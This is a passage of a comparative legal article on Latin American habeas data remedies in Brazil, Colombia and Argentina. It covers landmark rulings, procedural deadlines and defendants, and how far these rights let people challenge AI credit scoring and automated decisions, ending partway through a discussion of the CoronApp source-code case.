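# Habeas data and automated decisions: what Latin American data rights can do about AI

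## What is habeas data, and where did it come from?

Habeas data is a legal remedy, found mostly in Latin America, that lets a person find out what a database holds about them and have the entry updated, corrected or deleted. The Latin name imitates habeas corpus, the older remedy against unlawful detention. Just as a court can make a jailer produce a prisoner, it can make a record-keeper produce a record. Lawyers use the term both for the right to control data about oneself and for the court action that protects this right. Brazil was the first country to put it in its constitution, in 1988. Colombia followed in 1991 and Argentina in 1994, and Paraguay, Peru and Ecuador adopted their own versions in the same decade. Data-Pop Alliance, a research group that works on data and development, connects the region's attachment to the remedy with its history of repressive governments.

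Brazil, Colombia and Argentina later passed data protection statutes, which borrow heavily from European models and impose ongoing duties on anyone who handles personal data. The constitutional remedy remains in place, but it was designed for files. Today a bank or a welfare agency may use software to score people based on the contents of those files, and a developer may use personal data to train a model. It is unclear whether a right to inspect and correct a file gives people much influence over either practice.

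### What the constitutions provide

| Country | Provision | What a person may demand | Which records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1988, art. 5, item LXXII | Knowledge of information about themselves; correction, unless they prefer a confidential proceeding | Records and databanks of government bodies or bodies of a public character |
| Colombia | 1991, art. 15 | To know, update and rectify information about themselves | Databanks and files of public and private entities |
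| Argentina | 1994, art. 43, third paragraph | Knowledge of the data and their purpose; if the data are false or discriminatory, suppression, rectification, confidentiality or updating | Public registers and databanks, and private ones that exist to supply reports |

Brazil's clause creates a court action, but its "public character" wording leaves it open to argument whether the action covers private companies. Colombia's article creates a right but no procedure for enforcing it, so people use the tutela, a fast constitutional action open to anyone whose fundamental rights are at stake. This is why most Colombian rulings on habeas data are tutela rulings.

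Argentina made habeas data a branch of amparo, its fast court action for constitutional rights. This seems to be due to the politics of the 1994 constitutional reform. Puccinelli's *El hábeas data de la Constitución argentina* recounts that the reform grew out of a political deal, the Pact of Olivos, and that the law that followed fixed in advance which subjects the constitutional convention could debate. The list included habeas corpus and amparo but not habeas data. The delegates wrote habeas data into the amparo article, as a further use of "this action".

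Only the Argentine text mentions suppression, meaning deletion or blocking of data on the person's demand, and only for data that are false or discriminatory. A person harmed by an accurate record cannot have it suppressed without showing discrimination. The reference to confidentiality has proved more useful than it looks. In the Argentine Supreme Court's *c/ EN*, which lawyers call *Torres Abad*, a pensioner relied on article 43 to stop the state from using her social security data for purposes other than the one she had supplied them for. The court went on to strike down provisions of the data protection statute that let state bodies share personal data with each other without consent.

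The three articles give a person some power over a record, but none of them covers the decisions a bank or a ministry makes after reading it.

### Secret police, the disappeared and the credit bureau

Brazil's drafters had just come out of two decades of military rule. *O Habeas Data no sistema jurídico brasileiro* describes a secret information system headed by the Serviço Nacional de Informações (SNI), the national intelligence service. Its methods included torture, wiretapping and the falsification of data and documents. The falsification helps to explain why the clause covers correction as well as access, because people had reason to fear both that a file existed and that someone had invented its contents.

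Cretella Júnior (1988) called the new habeas data writ "innocuous" in the title of *O novo e inócuo "writ" constitucional*, published in the same quarter the constitution came into force. The first claims against the intelligence service, the SNI, gave this scepticism some support. Maria Tereza Sales Ribeiro sued the head of the SNI, and in *HD nº 02* (1989) a majority of judges at the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), a high federal court, declined to hear her claim. Airton Esteves Soares sued the same official and also failed, in the STJ's *Habeas Data nº 4*. He had not first asked the service for the information, so it had refused nothing, and the judges saw no injury to remedy. A prior request is still a normal first step in a habeas data case.

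In Argentina's best-known early case, Facundo Raúl Urteaga wanted to know what had happened to his brother Benito, whom press reports had listed as killed in an apartment outside Buenos Aires on 19 July 1976, during the dictatorship. He invoked article 43 to request whatever the intelligence services of the state, the armed forces and the police held on his brother. The lower courts rejected his claim because the data were not about him and he did not want to correct anything. The trial judge added that the constitution already provided a remedy for forced disappearance, habeas corpus. The courts' reading of article 43 was fair, since it refers to data relating to the person who sues.

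The Supreme Court reversed in *Urteaga, Facundo Raúl c/ Estado Nacional* (1998). Congress had not yet passed a law regulating habeas data, but the lead opinion held that a constitutional guarantee applies without one. It called the lower court's reading excessively formal and accepted a brother's standing to sue. Two months earlier, the Court had refused to order evidence for the mother of a disappeared woman, reasoning that the criminal case had no defendant left to prosecute. The lead opinion explained that this refusal applied only to the criminal case and left other routes open, and habeas data became one of them.

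The order required the agencies only to report whether their records showed Benito Urteaga's death and where his remains were. Facundo Urteaga had also asked who was responsible, but the order did not cover that. Two of the judges, Belluscio and López, would have granted the same relief through ordinary amparo, because they thought habeas data protects a person's own identity and privacy rather than a brother's search for the truth. The disagreement did not affect the relief in 1998, but it bears on any later attempt to use habeas data to get information that is not strictly a record about the claimant.

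Colombia had secret police files too, but the claims that reached its new Constitutional Court, the Corte Constitucional, in the early 1990s were about banks. The country's banking association ran a central register of debtors. In *T-486/92* (1992), the court held that people on the register had a right to know, update and rectify their entries, and that the banks' own right to information could not justify an injury to human dignity. It wrote that databanks have a great potential to violate rights such as privacy. Dionisio Méndez Beltrán, the claimant in *T-577/92* (1992), asked the courts to remove his name from the register.

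*T-022/93* (1993) comes closest to a modern scoring dispute. Alirio Martínez Serna tried to open a savings account at a branch of the Banco del Estado. The branch refused because the register showed an overdue debt to a different bank. One institution had reported the debt, another stored the record, and a third used it to reject him.

For years, judges alone made Colombia's rules on habeas data. In *T-729/02* (2002), the Corte Constitucional complained that the country still had no general statute on personal data and no ordinary procedure to protect people against database operators, so people had to rely on the tutela. The bill that Congress eventually passed dealt mainly with financial, credit and commercial data. The Court reviewed it in *C-1011/08* (2008) and used "habeas data" and "informational self-determination" as names for the same right.

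### Informational self-determination

The term "informational self-determination" came from Germany. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and held that people must be protected against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their data. The court was concerned with freedom more than secrecy, because people who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan and decide freely. High courts in Colombia and Argentina had adopted the term by the late 1990s. Informational self-determination is the interest that the law protects, and habeas data is one way to defend it in court.

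The idea gained regional force on 18 October 2023, when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states under the American Convention on Human Rights, decided *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” vs. Colombia* (2023). The claimants were members of a Colombian human rights organisation and their relatives. From the 1990s the armed forces, the police and the intelligence agency DAS had kept files on them. Between March 2003 and October 2005 a DAS unit known as G3 intercepted their calls and emails, followed them and photographed their homes. Its files covered their finances, families, travel and habits, and included profiles of the lawyers' personalities and moods. State agents also passed personal information to paramilitary groups.

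The lawyers had repeatedly asked the authorities to open the files and purge them, but got no satisfactory answers. Two official investigations let them see some of what the files contained, but gave them no real chance to have anything corrected or deleted. The Court found that this violated a right to informational self-determination, for both the 1990s files and G3's files. It derived the right from the Convention's guarantees of private life, access to information and judicial protection. It also treated the right as autonomous, so a person can claim a breach without first proving some other injury to privacy or reputation.

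EJIL: Talk!'s *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, a commentary on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, sets out the five entitlements in the judgment. A person may:

- know what data public bodies hold, where the data came from, their purpose, how long the body will keep them, who receives them and the general conditions of processing;
- have inaccurate, incomplete or outdated data put right;
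- have data erased if the body collected them unlawfully or no longer has a reason to keep them, so long as erasure does not damage other rights;
- object to processing that causes harm;
- receive the data in a machine-readable format and have them transferred.

This goes well beyond the constitutional texts of 1988 to 1994, and its authority extends beyond Colombia. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024), a report for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, points out that the Court's interpretations must inform the conduct of every state bound by the Convention, including Argentina and Brazil. In October 2025 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the Court's sister body, called on states to implement the right domestically.

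There are still reasons for caution. The Court declared that the right also applies to private databases, but the case was about state intelligence files, so it did not have to work out how. The entitlements also concern data. A claimant might try to stretch "conditions of processing" to cover how a system weighs facts and reaches a score, but nobody put that question to the Court. One of its judges, Rodrigo Mudrovitsch, raised AI in a separate opinion, as something that would increase the power of surveillance agencies.

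The victory in court did not open the archives at once. In June 2024, Colombia asked the Court about the order to purge the files and give access to them. One question was whether further victims had to wait for the purge to finish before they could claim reparations. The lawyers' collective argued that they did not. The Court considered the dispute in a second judgment, *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” vs. Colombia* (2024), a year after the first.

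### Four things a claim might target

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank buys her credit score from a bureau, a loan officer looks at it, and the bank turns her down. This is roughly what happened to Martínez Serna, except that software is now involved. If the woman wants to do something about the refusal, she has four possible targets.

**Input data** are the recorded facts about a person that go into a scoring system, such as debts and payment history. Habeas data has traditionally covered these facts. If a credit bureau wrongly lists a payment as missed, the Colombian cases of the 1990s already dealt with that kind of complaint.

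**The model** is the procedure that turns those facts into a score. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara explain that machine learning automatically generates complex algorithms from huge numbers of inputs. The bureau's supplier will have built its model from the histories of many borrowers. Hers may be among them, but the model contains no entry under her name that anyone could look up.

**The inference** is the score itself, a conclusion the system draws about her that neither she nor a lender supplied. Inferences can be more sensitive than a score. Del Campo (2025) notes in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* that such systems can infer health, political opinions or sexual orientation from data that look harmless. Whether an inference counts as data "about" a person is an important legal question, because a right to correct recorded facts does not obviously include a right to dispute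 an opinion. The DAS's psychological profiles were also inferences, though they needed no algorithm, and the Inter-American Court's finding covered the files that held them.

**The decision** is the bank's refusal. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara use "determinations" for predictions, classifications and decisions alike, which makes sense in a report about what states owe people. A habeas data analysis has to distinguish them because the score and the refusal come from different institutions. A loan officer formally made the refusal, so the decision is AI-assisted rather than automated, which matters for the statutory rules on automated decisions.

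Success against one target need not affect the next. The bureau might correct the false entry and recalculate the score, but the bank might never reopen the application. If every recorded fact is true and her score is low because the model treats people with her kind of job as poor risks, there is no false entry to correct. Even if she has her whole file deleted, the model, trained before the deletion, might work exactly as it did. Del Campo makes a related objection to data protection in general, that it is based on individual will, property and consent and so deals poorly with questions of public interest.

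Facundo Urteaga's case was simpler in this respect. He wanted to know what had happened to his brother, so access to the record was the outcome he sought. The woman at the bank wants a loan, or at least a fair hearing for her application, and seeing her file is only a step towards that. Any use of habeas data against an AI system therefore has to be judged by whether the remedy reaches the input data, the model, the inference and the decision, and whether reaching any of them changes what happens to the person affected.

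## Who can be sued, and how does a case run?

The woman whose loan application the bank rejected would first have to write to whoever holds her data. In all three countries a person normally makes this request before suing, and a judge is likely to turn away anyone who skipped it. She would also have to work out whom to write to, because the bureau, the bank and the company that built the scoring model are separate bodies, and habeas data can't be used against all of them in every country.

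### Three definitions of a defendant

Argentina's data protection statute, the Congreso de la Nación's *Ley 25.326* (2000), keeps the constitution's limit on which private databases are open to suit. Article 35 allows habeas data actions against the controllers and users of public databanks, and of private ones "intended to supply reports". Read literally, this covers a credit bureau but not a shop that keeps a customer list for its own use.

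The government adopted a broader reading in Decree 1558 of 2001, which implements the statute. The decree treats a private database as intended to supply reports if its use is not exclusively personal, or if its purpose is to pass data on, whether for money or free. Almost every company database meets this test. A company can object that a decree may not widen a statute, especially when the limiting words come from the constitution. The claimant can reply that article 24 of the statute itself requires private parties to register any database that is not for exclusively personal use, which would be odd if Congress cared only about businesses that sell reports.

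Under Brazil's Law 9.507 of 1997, which regulates the action, a register has what the constitution calls "public character" if its contents go or could go to third parties, or if it is not for the exclusive use of the body that produces or keeps it. The consumer code of 1990 had already classed credit bureaus and similar consumer databases as entities of public character. People seeking other private files have a weaker claim. In Recurso Extraordinário (RE) 165.304 (2000), a former employee of Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled bank, wanted to see her personnel file. The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's highest court, refused because it found that the file was not a register of public character and that the bank, as an employer, was not acting as a government body.

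The STF later rejected the internal-use argument for tax authorities in RE 673.707 (2015). Regliminas, a company that distributes vehicle parts, asked the federal revenue service for the records of its own tax payments, held in a system called Sincor, and the service refused. The lower courts sided with the service, reasoning that Sincor was not a public register because officials used it only internally. The STF unanimously reversed, holding that habeas data is the proper action for taxpayers seeking data on their own payments from the computer systems that support tax collection. The holding applies to federal, state and municipal tax authorities, and lower courts must follow it. Because the defendant was a government body, the ruling does not settle whether a private company can still rely on internal use.

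Colombia's constitution sets no such limit. The restriction there comes from Decree 2591 of 1991, which regulates the tutela and allows it against any public authority but against private parties only in listed situations. One of these is that the claimant has made a habeas data request to the private entity, so a Colombian can bring a tutela against almost any company by first sending it a request.

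Two Colombian statutes set out who has which duties. Law 1266 of 2008 covers financial and credit data, and distinguishes between the source that reports a debt, the operator that runs the database and the user who consults it. Law 1581 of 2012 covers personal data in general. It places duties on the controller and the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. A controller may be a person or a company, public or private, and is responsible for any damage its processing causes, as Calderón Benítez (2025) explains in *Datos personales*, a short guide from the Universidad de los Andes.

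A body that is neither controller nor processor of the data can still face a tutela. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-143 de 2022* (2022), four women sued over CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, which airport staff had treated as compulsory for boarding domestic flights. The National Health Institute controlled the data, and a public digital agency processed it. The court still accepted the private companies that ran the airports as defendants, because they provided a public service. This could matter for AI, because the office that makes people submit to a system is often not the one that runs it.

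### A bureau, a lender, a welfare agency and a foreign AI company

Credit bureaus are the clearest example of who can be sued. Their business is supplying reports, so they fall within even the narrowest reading of the Argentine statute. Brazil's consumer code names them, and Colombia's Law 1266 exists largely because of them. Bureaus tend to blame the lender for errors. In the Juzgado Once Administrativo del Circuito de Ibagué's *Sentencia de primera instancia* (2023), a Colombian tutela over old debts, the bureau TransUnion argued that it had no direct relationship with the claimant and could not know whether what lenders reported was true. A claimant who writes only to the bureau may therefore get only the lender's version of the debt.

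The lender's internal scoring model is much harder to reach. In Argentina the claimant would rely on the decree, and the bank would answer that its model supplies reports to nobody outside. She could also argue from the statute alone, which defines a user as anyone who processes data at their own discretion, in their own files or by connecting to someone else's. A bank that looks her up at the bureau is a user of a database that plainly exists to supply reports, and article 35 lists users among the defendants. This argument would probably get her the bureau's data as the bank received them, but it is a weaker basis for demanding the score that the bank calculated itself and keeps in its own files.

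Brazil's habeas data is the least suited to a claim against the lender. A score that never leaves the bank looks like information for the bank's exclusive use, and the Banco do Brasil ruling supports that reading. The LGPD covers any controller, public or private, so the claimant could bring an ordinary lawsuit under it or petition the ANPD, the data protection authority, but she would lose habeas data's special procedure and short deadlines. In Colombia she would write to the bank and could then bring a tutela, as Martínez Serna did.

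A welfare agency is a public body, so all three countries allow the claim. In Argentina the agency may refuse access to protect national defence, public order or the rights of third parties, or during an inquiry into tax, pension or criminal matters. It must give reasons, and if the case reaches court, it must prove that the exception applies. The judge may inspect the data personally while keeping them confidential. A Brazilian agency that called its fraud-detection database an internal tool would have to explain why RE 673.707 should not apply. But that ruling concerned payment records, which are input data, so the agency could accept it and still argue that it does not cover risk labels.

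The first question in suing a foreign AI company is whether a local court has power over it. Argentina's article 36 lets claimants sue where they live, and sends cases about databases that are part of international networks to federal judges. The LGPD applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in Brazil or collect data there, and it allows the authorities to notify them through a local office. Colombia's Law 1581 applies to processing on Colombian territory, and in 2019 the SIC, Colombia's data protection authority, relied on it to order Facebook to improve the security of Colombian users' data.

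The other question is whether the company's database is of a kind the action covers. A developer could say that it gathered its training text to build a model, and that it neither supplies reports nor runs a register of public character. A claimant could answer that a chatbot in practice supplies reports about named people when it answers strangers' questions about them. The Brazilian definition seems more open to this argument than the Argentine one, since it requires only that the information could go to third parties. A Brazilian thesis, *Habeas data e tutela jurisdicional da privacidade*, argues for a broad approach in which the action would let people prevent social networks and credit bureaus from misusing their data, as well as obtain and correct it. Colombian law covers any controller, so the question does not arise there, but a judge in a small town would have to get an order to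 a company with no office in the country.

### The prior request

In 1990 the STJ turned its ground for rejecting Soares's claim into a general rule, Súmula 2, a one-sentence statement of settled case law. Under this rule, habeas data is not available unless the administrative authority has refused the information. The STF added in Recurso em Habeas Data 22 (1991) that a failure to answer counts as a refusal, so an agency cannot block a claim by ignoring the request. Wald and Fonseca (1998) observe that the 1997 law adopted the Súmula's principle.

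Brazil's Law 9.507 requires claimants to attach proof that the data holder refused their request or didn't answer in time. The holder has 48 hours to decide on a request for access and another 24 to tell the person, who can sue after a refusal or after ten days without an answer. For a correction, the holder has ten days, and the person can sue after fifteen days without an answer. Someone whose data are accurate but misleading, for instance because they are disputing a debt, can ask the holder to add a note to the entry and can sue if fifteen days pass without an answer. The Brazilian action doesn't cover deletion, so claimants must use the LGPD for that.

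In Argentina the data holder has ten calendar days to answer a formal demand for access. If it doesn't answer, or answers inadequately, the person can bring a habeas data action. Access is free once every six months, or more often if the person shows a legitimate interest. The holder has five working days to act on a demand to correct, update or suppress data. While checking a disputed entry, the holder must either block it or tell anyone who asks about it that it is under review.

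In Colombia, a data holder must answer a request to see data within ten working days, and a claim for correction, updating or suppression within fifteen. It can take up to eight more working days on a claim if it explains the delay. Within two working days of receiving a complete claim, it must mark the entry as under dispute. For credit data, Congress added a rule in 2021 that treats a claim as accepted if the source or operator misses the deadline.

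The Colombian judges took the prior request from Law 1581, where it is a condition for complaining to the SIC, and applied it to the tutela as well. Their reasoning was that there is no point in going to an authority while the data holder doesn't know what the person wants. The court illustrated the rule in T-143 with four earlier deletion cases, and in all of them the outcome on admissibility followed the prior request:

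| Ruling | Defendant | Prior request? | Tutela admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-139 of 2017 | Municipality of Murindó | No | No |
| T-490 of 2018 | A school | Yes | Yes |
| T-509 of 2020 | National prosecutor's office | Yes | Yes |
| T-234 of 2021 | National police | No | No |

The rule is easy to satisfy when the person knows who holds the data, but hard if a bank or ministry has used a system without telling anyone. Argentina's statute partly addresses this. Anyone can ask the control authority which databases exist, what they are for and who runs them, and the register is public and free. In court, claimants must give reasons for believing that a particular database holds information about them, but under article 38 judges must take a broad view of those reasons when deciding whether to demand the data. These provisions don't help with a database whose owner never registered it.

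### From filing to appeal

Argentine habeas data follows the amparo procedure. The claimant files in writing, identifies the database as precisely as possible, and explains why the information is discriminatory, false or inaccurate. They can ask for a note about the lawsuit to appear on the entry while the case runs. If the defect is obvious, the judge can block the entry provisionally.

The judge then orders the defendant to send the information, normally within five working days. Article 39 also lets the judge ask about the technical medium, the documents behind the collection of the data and any other relevant matter, which seems wide enough to include how a scoring system obtained its inputs. A private company cannot refuse by claiming confidentiality, except to protect journalists' sources. The defendant must also explain why it recorded the information and why it didn't comply with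 the prior request.

Once the report arrives, the claimant has three days to add a demand for suppression, correction, confidentiality or updating, and the defendant has three days to respond. The claimant can therefore sue to see the file and then challenge its contents in the same case. If the claim succeeds, the judgment states what must be done with the data and by when.

Brazil's procedure is less flexible. The authority has ten days to answer, the public prosecutor's office has five to give an opinion, and the judge has five to decide. If the claim succeeds, the judge sets a day and hour for the defendant to hand over the information or prove that it has made the correction. Someone who finds an error in the information may have to start again, because a claim for correction needs its own proof of refusal. The rank of the authority determines the court. The STF hears claims about the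 president's acts and the STJ those about ministers' acts, while ordinary federal or state judges hear most of the rest.

The Colombian tutela is the fastest and simplest procedure. The claimant needs no lawyer and, in urgent cases, can state the claim orally. The defendant has one to three days to report, and if it doesn't, the judge may take the claimant's facts as true. In Ibagué, the judge admitted the case on the day it arrived and gave the defendants two days to report. The constitution requires a ruling within ten days.

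Who may sue is rarely a problem today. Two years after the *Urteaga* ruling accepted a brother's standing, the Argentine Congress provided in article 34 that a person's successors may sue, whether they are in the direct line or collateral relatives up to the second degree, which includes siblings. Companies can also sue in Argentina, and the national ombudsman can join a case to support a claimant. Brazil also lets companies sue, as Regliminas did.

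| Step | Argentina | Brazil | Colombia (tutela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Law 25.326; amparo rules fill the gaps | Law 9.507/1997 | Decree 2591/1991; Laws 1266/2008 and 1581/2012 for the prior request |
| Answer to a request for access | 10 calendar days | 48 hours, plus 24 to notify; suit possible after 10 days' silence | 10 working days, plus up to 5 |
| Answer to a request for correction | 5 working days | 10 days; suit possible after 15 days' silence | 15 working days, plus up to 8 |
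| Defendant's report to the judge | Up to 5 working days, which the judge may extend | 10 days | 1 to 3 days |
| Judgment | No fixed limit in the habeas data chapter | 5 days, after 5 for the prosecutor's opinion | 10 days from filing |
| Time to appeal | 48 hours | 15 working days | 3 days; the higher judge has 20 to rule |
| Does an appeal suspend the order? | Normally yes | No | No |
| Court fees | None if the claim succeeds | None | None |
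| Lawyer | Required | Required | Not required |

On paper, a Brazilian or a Colombian who gets no answer to an access request could have a judgment about a month after writing the letter, though real cases often take longer. For most people, whether they need a lawyer is probably a bigger difference than how long the case takes. Even when there is no court fee, a lawyer can cost more than the sum in dispute, unless the claimant qualifies for a public defender.

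### The CoronApp case

T-143 most clearly shows how the prior request works against people with a decent complaint. In October 2020 three of the women, including the congresswoman Juanita Goebertus, installed CoronApp because they feared missing their flights, although the health ministry's rules only recommended it. The fourth, the journalist Claudia Julieta Duque, had refused to use the app because DAS agents had illegally intercepted her communications years earlier. She went to court before her trip, failed to get an interim order, flew on 6 December and handed over her data like the others.

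The women asked that the airports stop demanding the app and that the National Health Institute delete their data. The Corte Constitucional treated these requests separately. It accepted the tutela about the compulsory installation because no other procedure was suitable. The airport companies were neither controllers nor processors, so the women could not have made a statutory claim to them or complained about them to the SIC. Accepting the tutela had limited practical value by then, because the ministry had removed the app from its airport rules in June 2021.

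The court rejected the deletion claims because none of the women had asked the institute or its processor to delete anything. The women said that deletion would have been pointless, since they would have to supply the same data on their next flight, and that the app's privacy policy was too vague to tell them how to proceed. The court replied that they were guessing at the answer to a request they had never made, and that the statute clearly sets out who receives a claim and the deadline for answering it.

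Duque's situation was more difficult. The same court had protected her in 2008, and an administrative court had held the state liable for the interceptions, yet she now had to ask a state body to delete data about her movements before any judge would consider her request. The court accepted this because the deadlines for an answer were short and it found no evidence that the app's data had added to the danger she faced, and no sign of a security failure or improper transfer. These are fair points about the evidence she had, but a person in her position would find it very hard to show what a security agency had done with data it obtained in secret. The exception for urgent harm may therefore be of little use to the people who most need it.

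The women filed their tutela in late November 2020, and the court ruled on 26 April 2022. If they had written to the institute, then within a few weeks they would have had an answer or been able to act on its failure to reply.

### The SIC complaint and the tutela

The women had also avoided the SIC because they believed it could only have public officials disciplined. The SIC can fine private parties but not public bodies, and must refer a public body's breach to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines officials. But it can also order a public body to correct or delete data. The SIC told the court it had issued at least 105 orders to public bodies about data security. One order it cited, from 2019, made the civil service department delete information on public managers' sexual orientation and personal social media accounts.

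Dávila Martínez's *Procedimiento para el trámite de reclamos relacionados con la protección del derecho* (2024), the SIC's manual, describes how officials handle these complaints. They first check whether the person has made a claim to the data holder. If not, they may forward the complaint to the holder and tell the person to return if the reply is negative or doesn't come within fifteen working days. This is more lenient than tutela, where the judge can declare the case inadmissible. If the person wrote to the holder and the SIC at the same time, officials can close the file. They can also ask for missing documents, and treat the complaint as withdrawn if the person doesn't supply them within a month.

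If the complaint goes ahead, the SIC asks the data holder for an explanation. It can also request information from third parties and ask its investigations branch for help, including inspection visits. It then either issues an order or closes the case. Both sides have ten working days to appeal. Officials check afterwards whether the holder has complied and pass suspected breaches to the branch that can impose penalties.

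The main drawback of the SIC procedure is time. The manual allows six months for the preliminary stage, twelve more for a decision after the request for explanations, and six for an appeal. A first decision can therefore take eighteen months, and two years with an appeal, against ten days for a tutela. This delay weakens part of the reasoning in T-143, which described the claim to the holder and the SIC procedure together as suitable and effective. The claim to the holder is quick, but a complaint that can take eighteen months is not much use to someone who needs a loan or a welfare payment now.

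Judges decide case by case whether a claimant should have gone to the SIC before filing a tutela. The constitution makes the tutela a last resort, available when the person has no other *judicial* remedy. The SIC is an administrative body, so on a literal reading claimants would never have to go there first. The court rejected that reading because it would leave the SIC procedure with little purpose. It told judges to consider whether the claimant could have used the ordinary procedures, or whether something exceptional justified going straight to court. A judge can also grant a temporary tutela to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that is imminent, serious and in need of urgent action. The claimant then has at most four months to start the main proceedings.

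This leaves some doubt about whether a person whose written request the data holder has refused can go directly to a judge. The two claimants in the court's table who had made a prior request had their tutelas admitted, which suggests that a refusal is enough. But in T-143 the court also criticised the women for bypassing the SIC, and its instructions give a cautious judge grounds to require that step too. The result in T-143 didn't depend on this point, because the women had made no request to the data holder.

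In the Ibagué case, Flor Mireya Beltrán Marroquín tried both routes at once. She said she had written to the bureaus, the companies holding her old debts and the SIC on 7 March 2023. The SIC registered her complaint on 9 March, and she filed her tutela on 24 March, before fifteen working days had passed. She asked for the deletion of all negative entries within 24 hours and for fines on the companies. AV Villas, the original bank, replied that it had sold the debts and no longer reported them. TransUnion and the debt buyer QNT denied receiving any request from her.

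QNT also argued that she should have complained to the SIC. The SIC's lawyers told the judge that she had, and that they were still waiting for her to send either the refusal or a statement that fifteen working days had passed. They added that her tutela, because it concerned the same facts, automatically transferred the matter from the SIC to the judge. Under the 2024 manual, officials can spot such overlaps early by asking complainants whether they have brought a tutela on the same facts and requesting a copy of any ruling.

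## Can people find out what an automated system used and how it scored them?

Once the rejected loan applicant knows whom to write to, she has to decide what to ask for. Her payment history is the easiest to get, because habeas data exists to give people access to records like that. She could also ask where each entry came from, what score the bureau gave her, and which criteria and weights produced the score. The hardest to get is the source code, the written instructions that make up the software. Companies resist more as requests move from facts about her to their own methods.

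| What she asks for | Argentina | Brazil | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their source | Yes | Yes | Yes, for credit data |
| Score | Yes, from a credit bureau | Yes, from a credit bureau | Probably, from a credit bureau |
| Criteria | The "logic", if the decision was fully automated | The main criteria, subject to trade secrets | From public bodies; no express rule for private ones |
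| Exact weights or formula | No express right | No | No express right |
| Source code | No express right | No express right | From public bodies, case by case |

Argentina's Law 25.326 dates from 2000, but some of its wording suits credit scores well. Under article 15, the data holder must give a person her whole record in clear language and without codes, even if she asked about only part of it. Decree 1558 lets her ask where the data came from. Article 26 requires credit bureaus to disclose the "evaluations and appreciations" about her they have communicated in the last six months. A score is an evaluation, so she should be able to learn what score the bureau sent to the bank. This rule doesn't cover a score that the bank calculated for itself and sent to nobody.

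In Resolution 4 of 2019, Argentina's data protection authority, the AAIP, stated that people can ask for an explanation of the logic behind a decision that rests only on automated processing and does them significant harm. It based this on article 15, which requires data holders to explain the terms they use in a record. A company could dispute that reading, because explaining a term is not obviously the same as explaining how a system reached its result.

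In Colombia, a lender must warn people before it reports a missed payment, so they should know where a bad entry came from. Law 1581 also lets them ask how a controller has used their data. A 2021 amendment to the credit data law requires companies to update scores when they remove negative data, which supports the argument that a score is part of the person's record. No Colombian statute expressly gives people the right to see a private lender's criteria.

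### Brazil: the data but not the formula

In November 2014, the STJ used a case from Rio Grande do Sul to settle a question about credit scoring that was common to many lawsuits. In that decision, known as Tema 710, the court held that scoring is lawful and that companies don't need the consumer's consent. Under the STJ's *Súmula 550* (2015), which summarizes the rule, consumers may ask for clarification about the personal information that went into the score and where it came from.

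The 2014 ruling did not extend this to the formula. Justice Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, who wrote the lead opinion, treated the mathematical method as a business secret. He relied on a 2011 law on credit databases, which entitles people to know the main elements and criteria of a risk assessment but protects business secrecy. Keeping the method secret is in some tension with another part of the ruling, in which the STJ told companies to respect privacy and "maximum transparency" when they assess credit risk.

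The compromise is defensible because a bureau's formula is its main product, and a rival could copy it if it were disclosed. In *Right to Informational Self-Determination in the Credit Market*, Colaço and Sampaio think scoring and control over one's own data can coexist, since shared payment data make lending cheaper and credit easier to get. But someone who learns that a bureau considered her age, address and payment history still can't tell which of them led the lender to refuse her a loan.

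The STJ also described scoring as a statistical method that "does not constitute a databank", and repeated the point in a later ruling (STJ, 2024). Brazil's constitution applies habeas data to records and databanks, so a bureau could accept that habeas data gives people access to the stored facts but argue that it does not cover the scoring method.

The information consumers do get can still be valuable, because they don't need the scoring formula to claim moral damages under the 2014 ruling. The company that supplies the score, the database manager, the data source and the lender may all be liable if they use excessive or sensitive information, or if the consumer proves that a lender wrongly refused credit because of incorrect or outdated data.

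Getting the information through a lawsuit is harder. In another leading case, Tema 915 of 2016, the STJ required people who sue for documents about their score to show that they first asked the scoring company for them and that a lender refused them credit because of the score. This is somewhat circular, since the documents may be the best evidence of how the score affected the lender's decision. A letter from the lender explaining the refusal would solve the problem, but the lender may not be willing to write one.

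The LGPD, passed in 2018, widened the right beyond data and sources. Under article 20 §1, a controller must on request give "clear and adequate" information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, subject to commercial and industrial secrets. If the company withholds the information as a trade secret, the ANPD may, but need not, audit the system for discrimination. The woman wouldn't learn from an audit why the bank turned her down, and the audit would miss a model that is inaccurate but not discriminatory.

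Article 20 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank could argue that it doesn't apply because a loan officer signed the refusal. Article 19 may help, because it entitles people to receive, within 15 days, a full statement of the origin of their data, the criteria used and the purpose of the processing, whether or not a machine made the decision. This right is also subject to trade secrets. Access is especially important because people can't avoid scoring by withholding consent. Maranhão and Campos point out that the LGPD treats credit protection as a separate legal ground for processing.

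### The CoronApp source code

Colombia has gone furthest on source code, in a case about CoronApp, the Covid-19 app that the four women in T-143 had objected to. On 6 August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked the Agencia Nacional Digital, the public agency that developed the app, for the app's source code and the record of changes between versions, but not for any personal data. In October the agency refused, arguing that disclosure could put users' data at risk and that the app was still unfinished. He asked it to reconsider, and in November it refused again, adding that the National Health Institute owned the copyright.

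Upegui filed a tutela in December 2020 and lost twice within three months. The appeal tribunal asked its own IT staff for a report, and they found that the code contained no users' data but that publishing it might help someone find security flaws. The tribunal considered that risk sufficient reason to rule against Upegui, and also accepted the copyright argument.

The Corte Constitucional reversed both rulings in *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025). Upegui had relied on article 74 of the constitution, which gives everyone access to public documents, and on Law 1712 of 2014, which regulates that access. Applicants under these rules don't have to show that the information is about them, so Upegui avoided the main obstacle to getting source code through habeas data, which is that code isn't data about anyone.

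Under Law 1712, a body that wants to keep information secret has to prove four things:

- secrecy serves a legitimate aim under the constitution or the law;
- one of the exceptions listed in articles 18 and 19 of the law applies;
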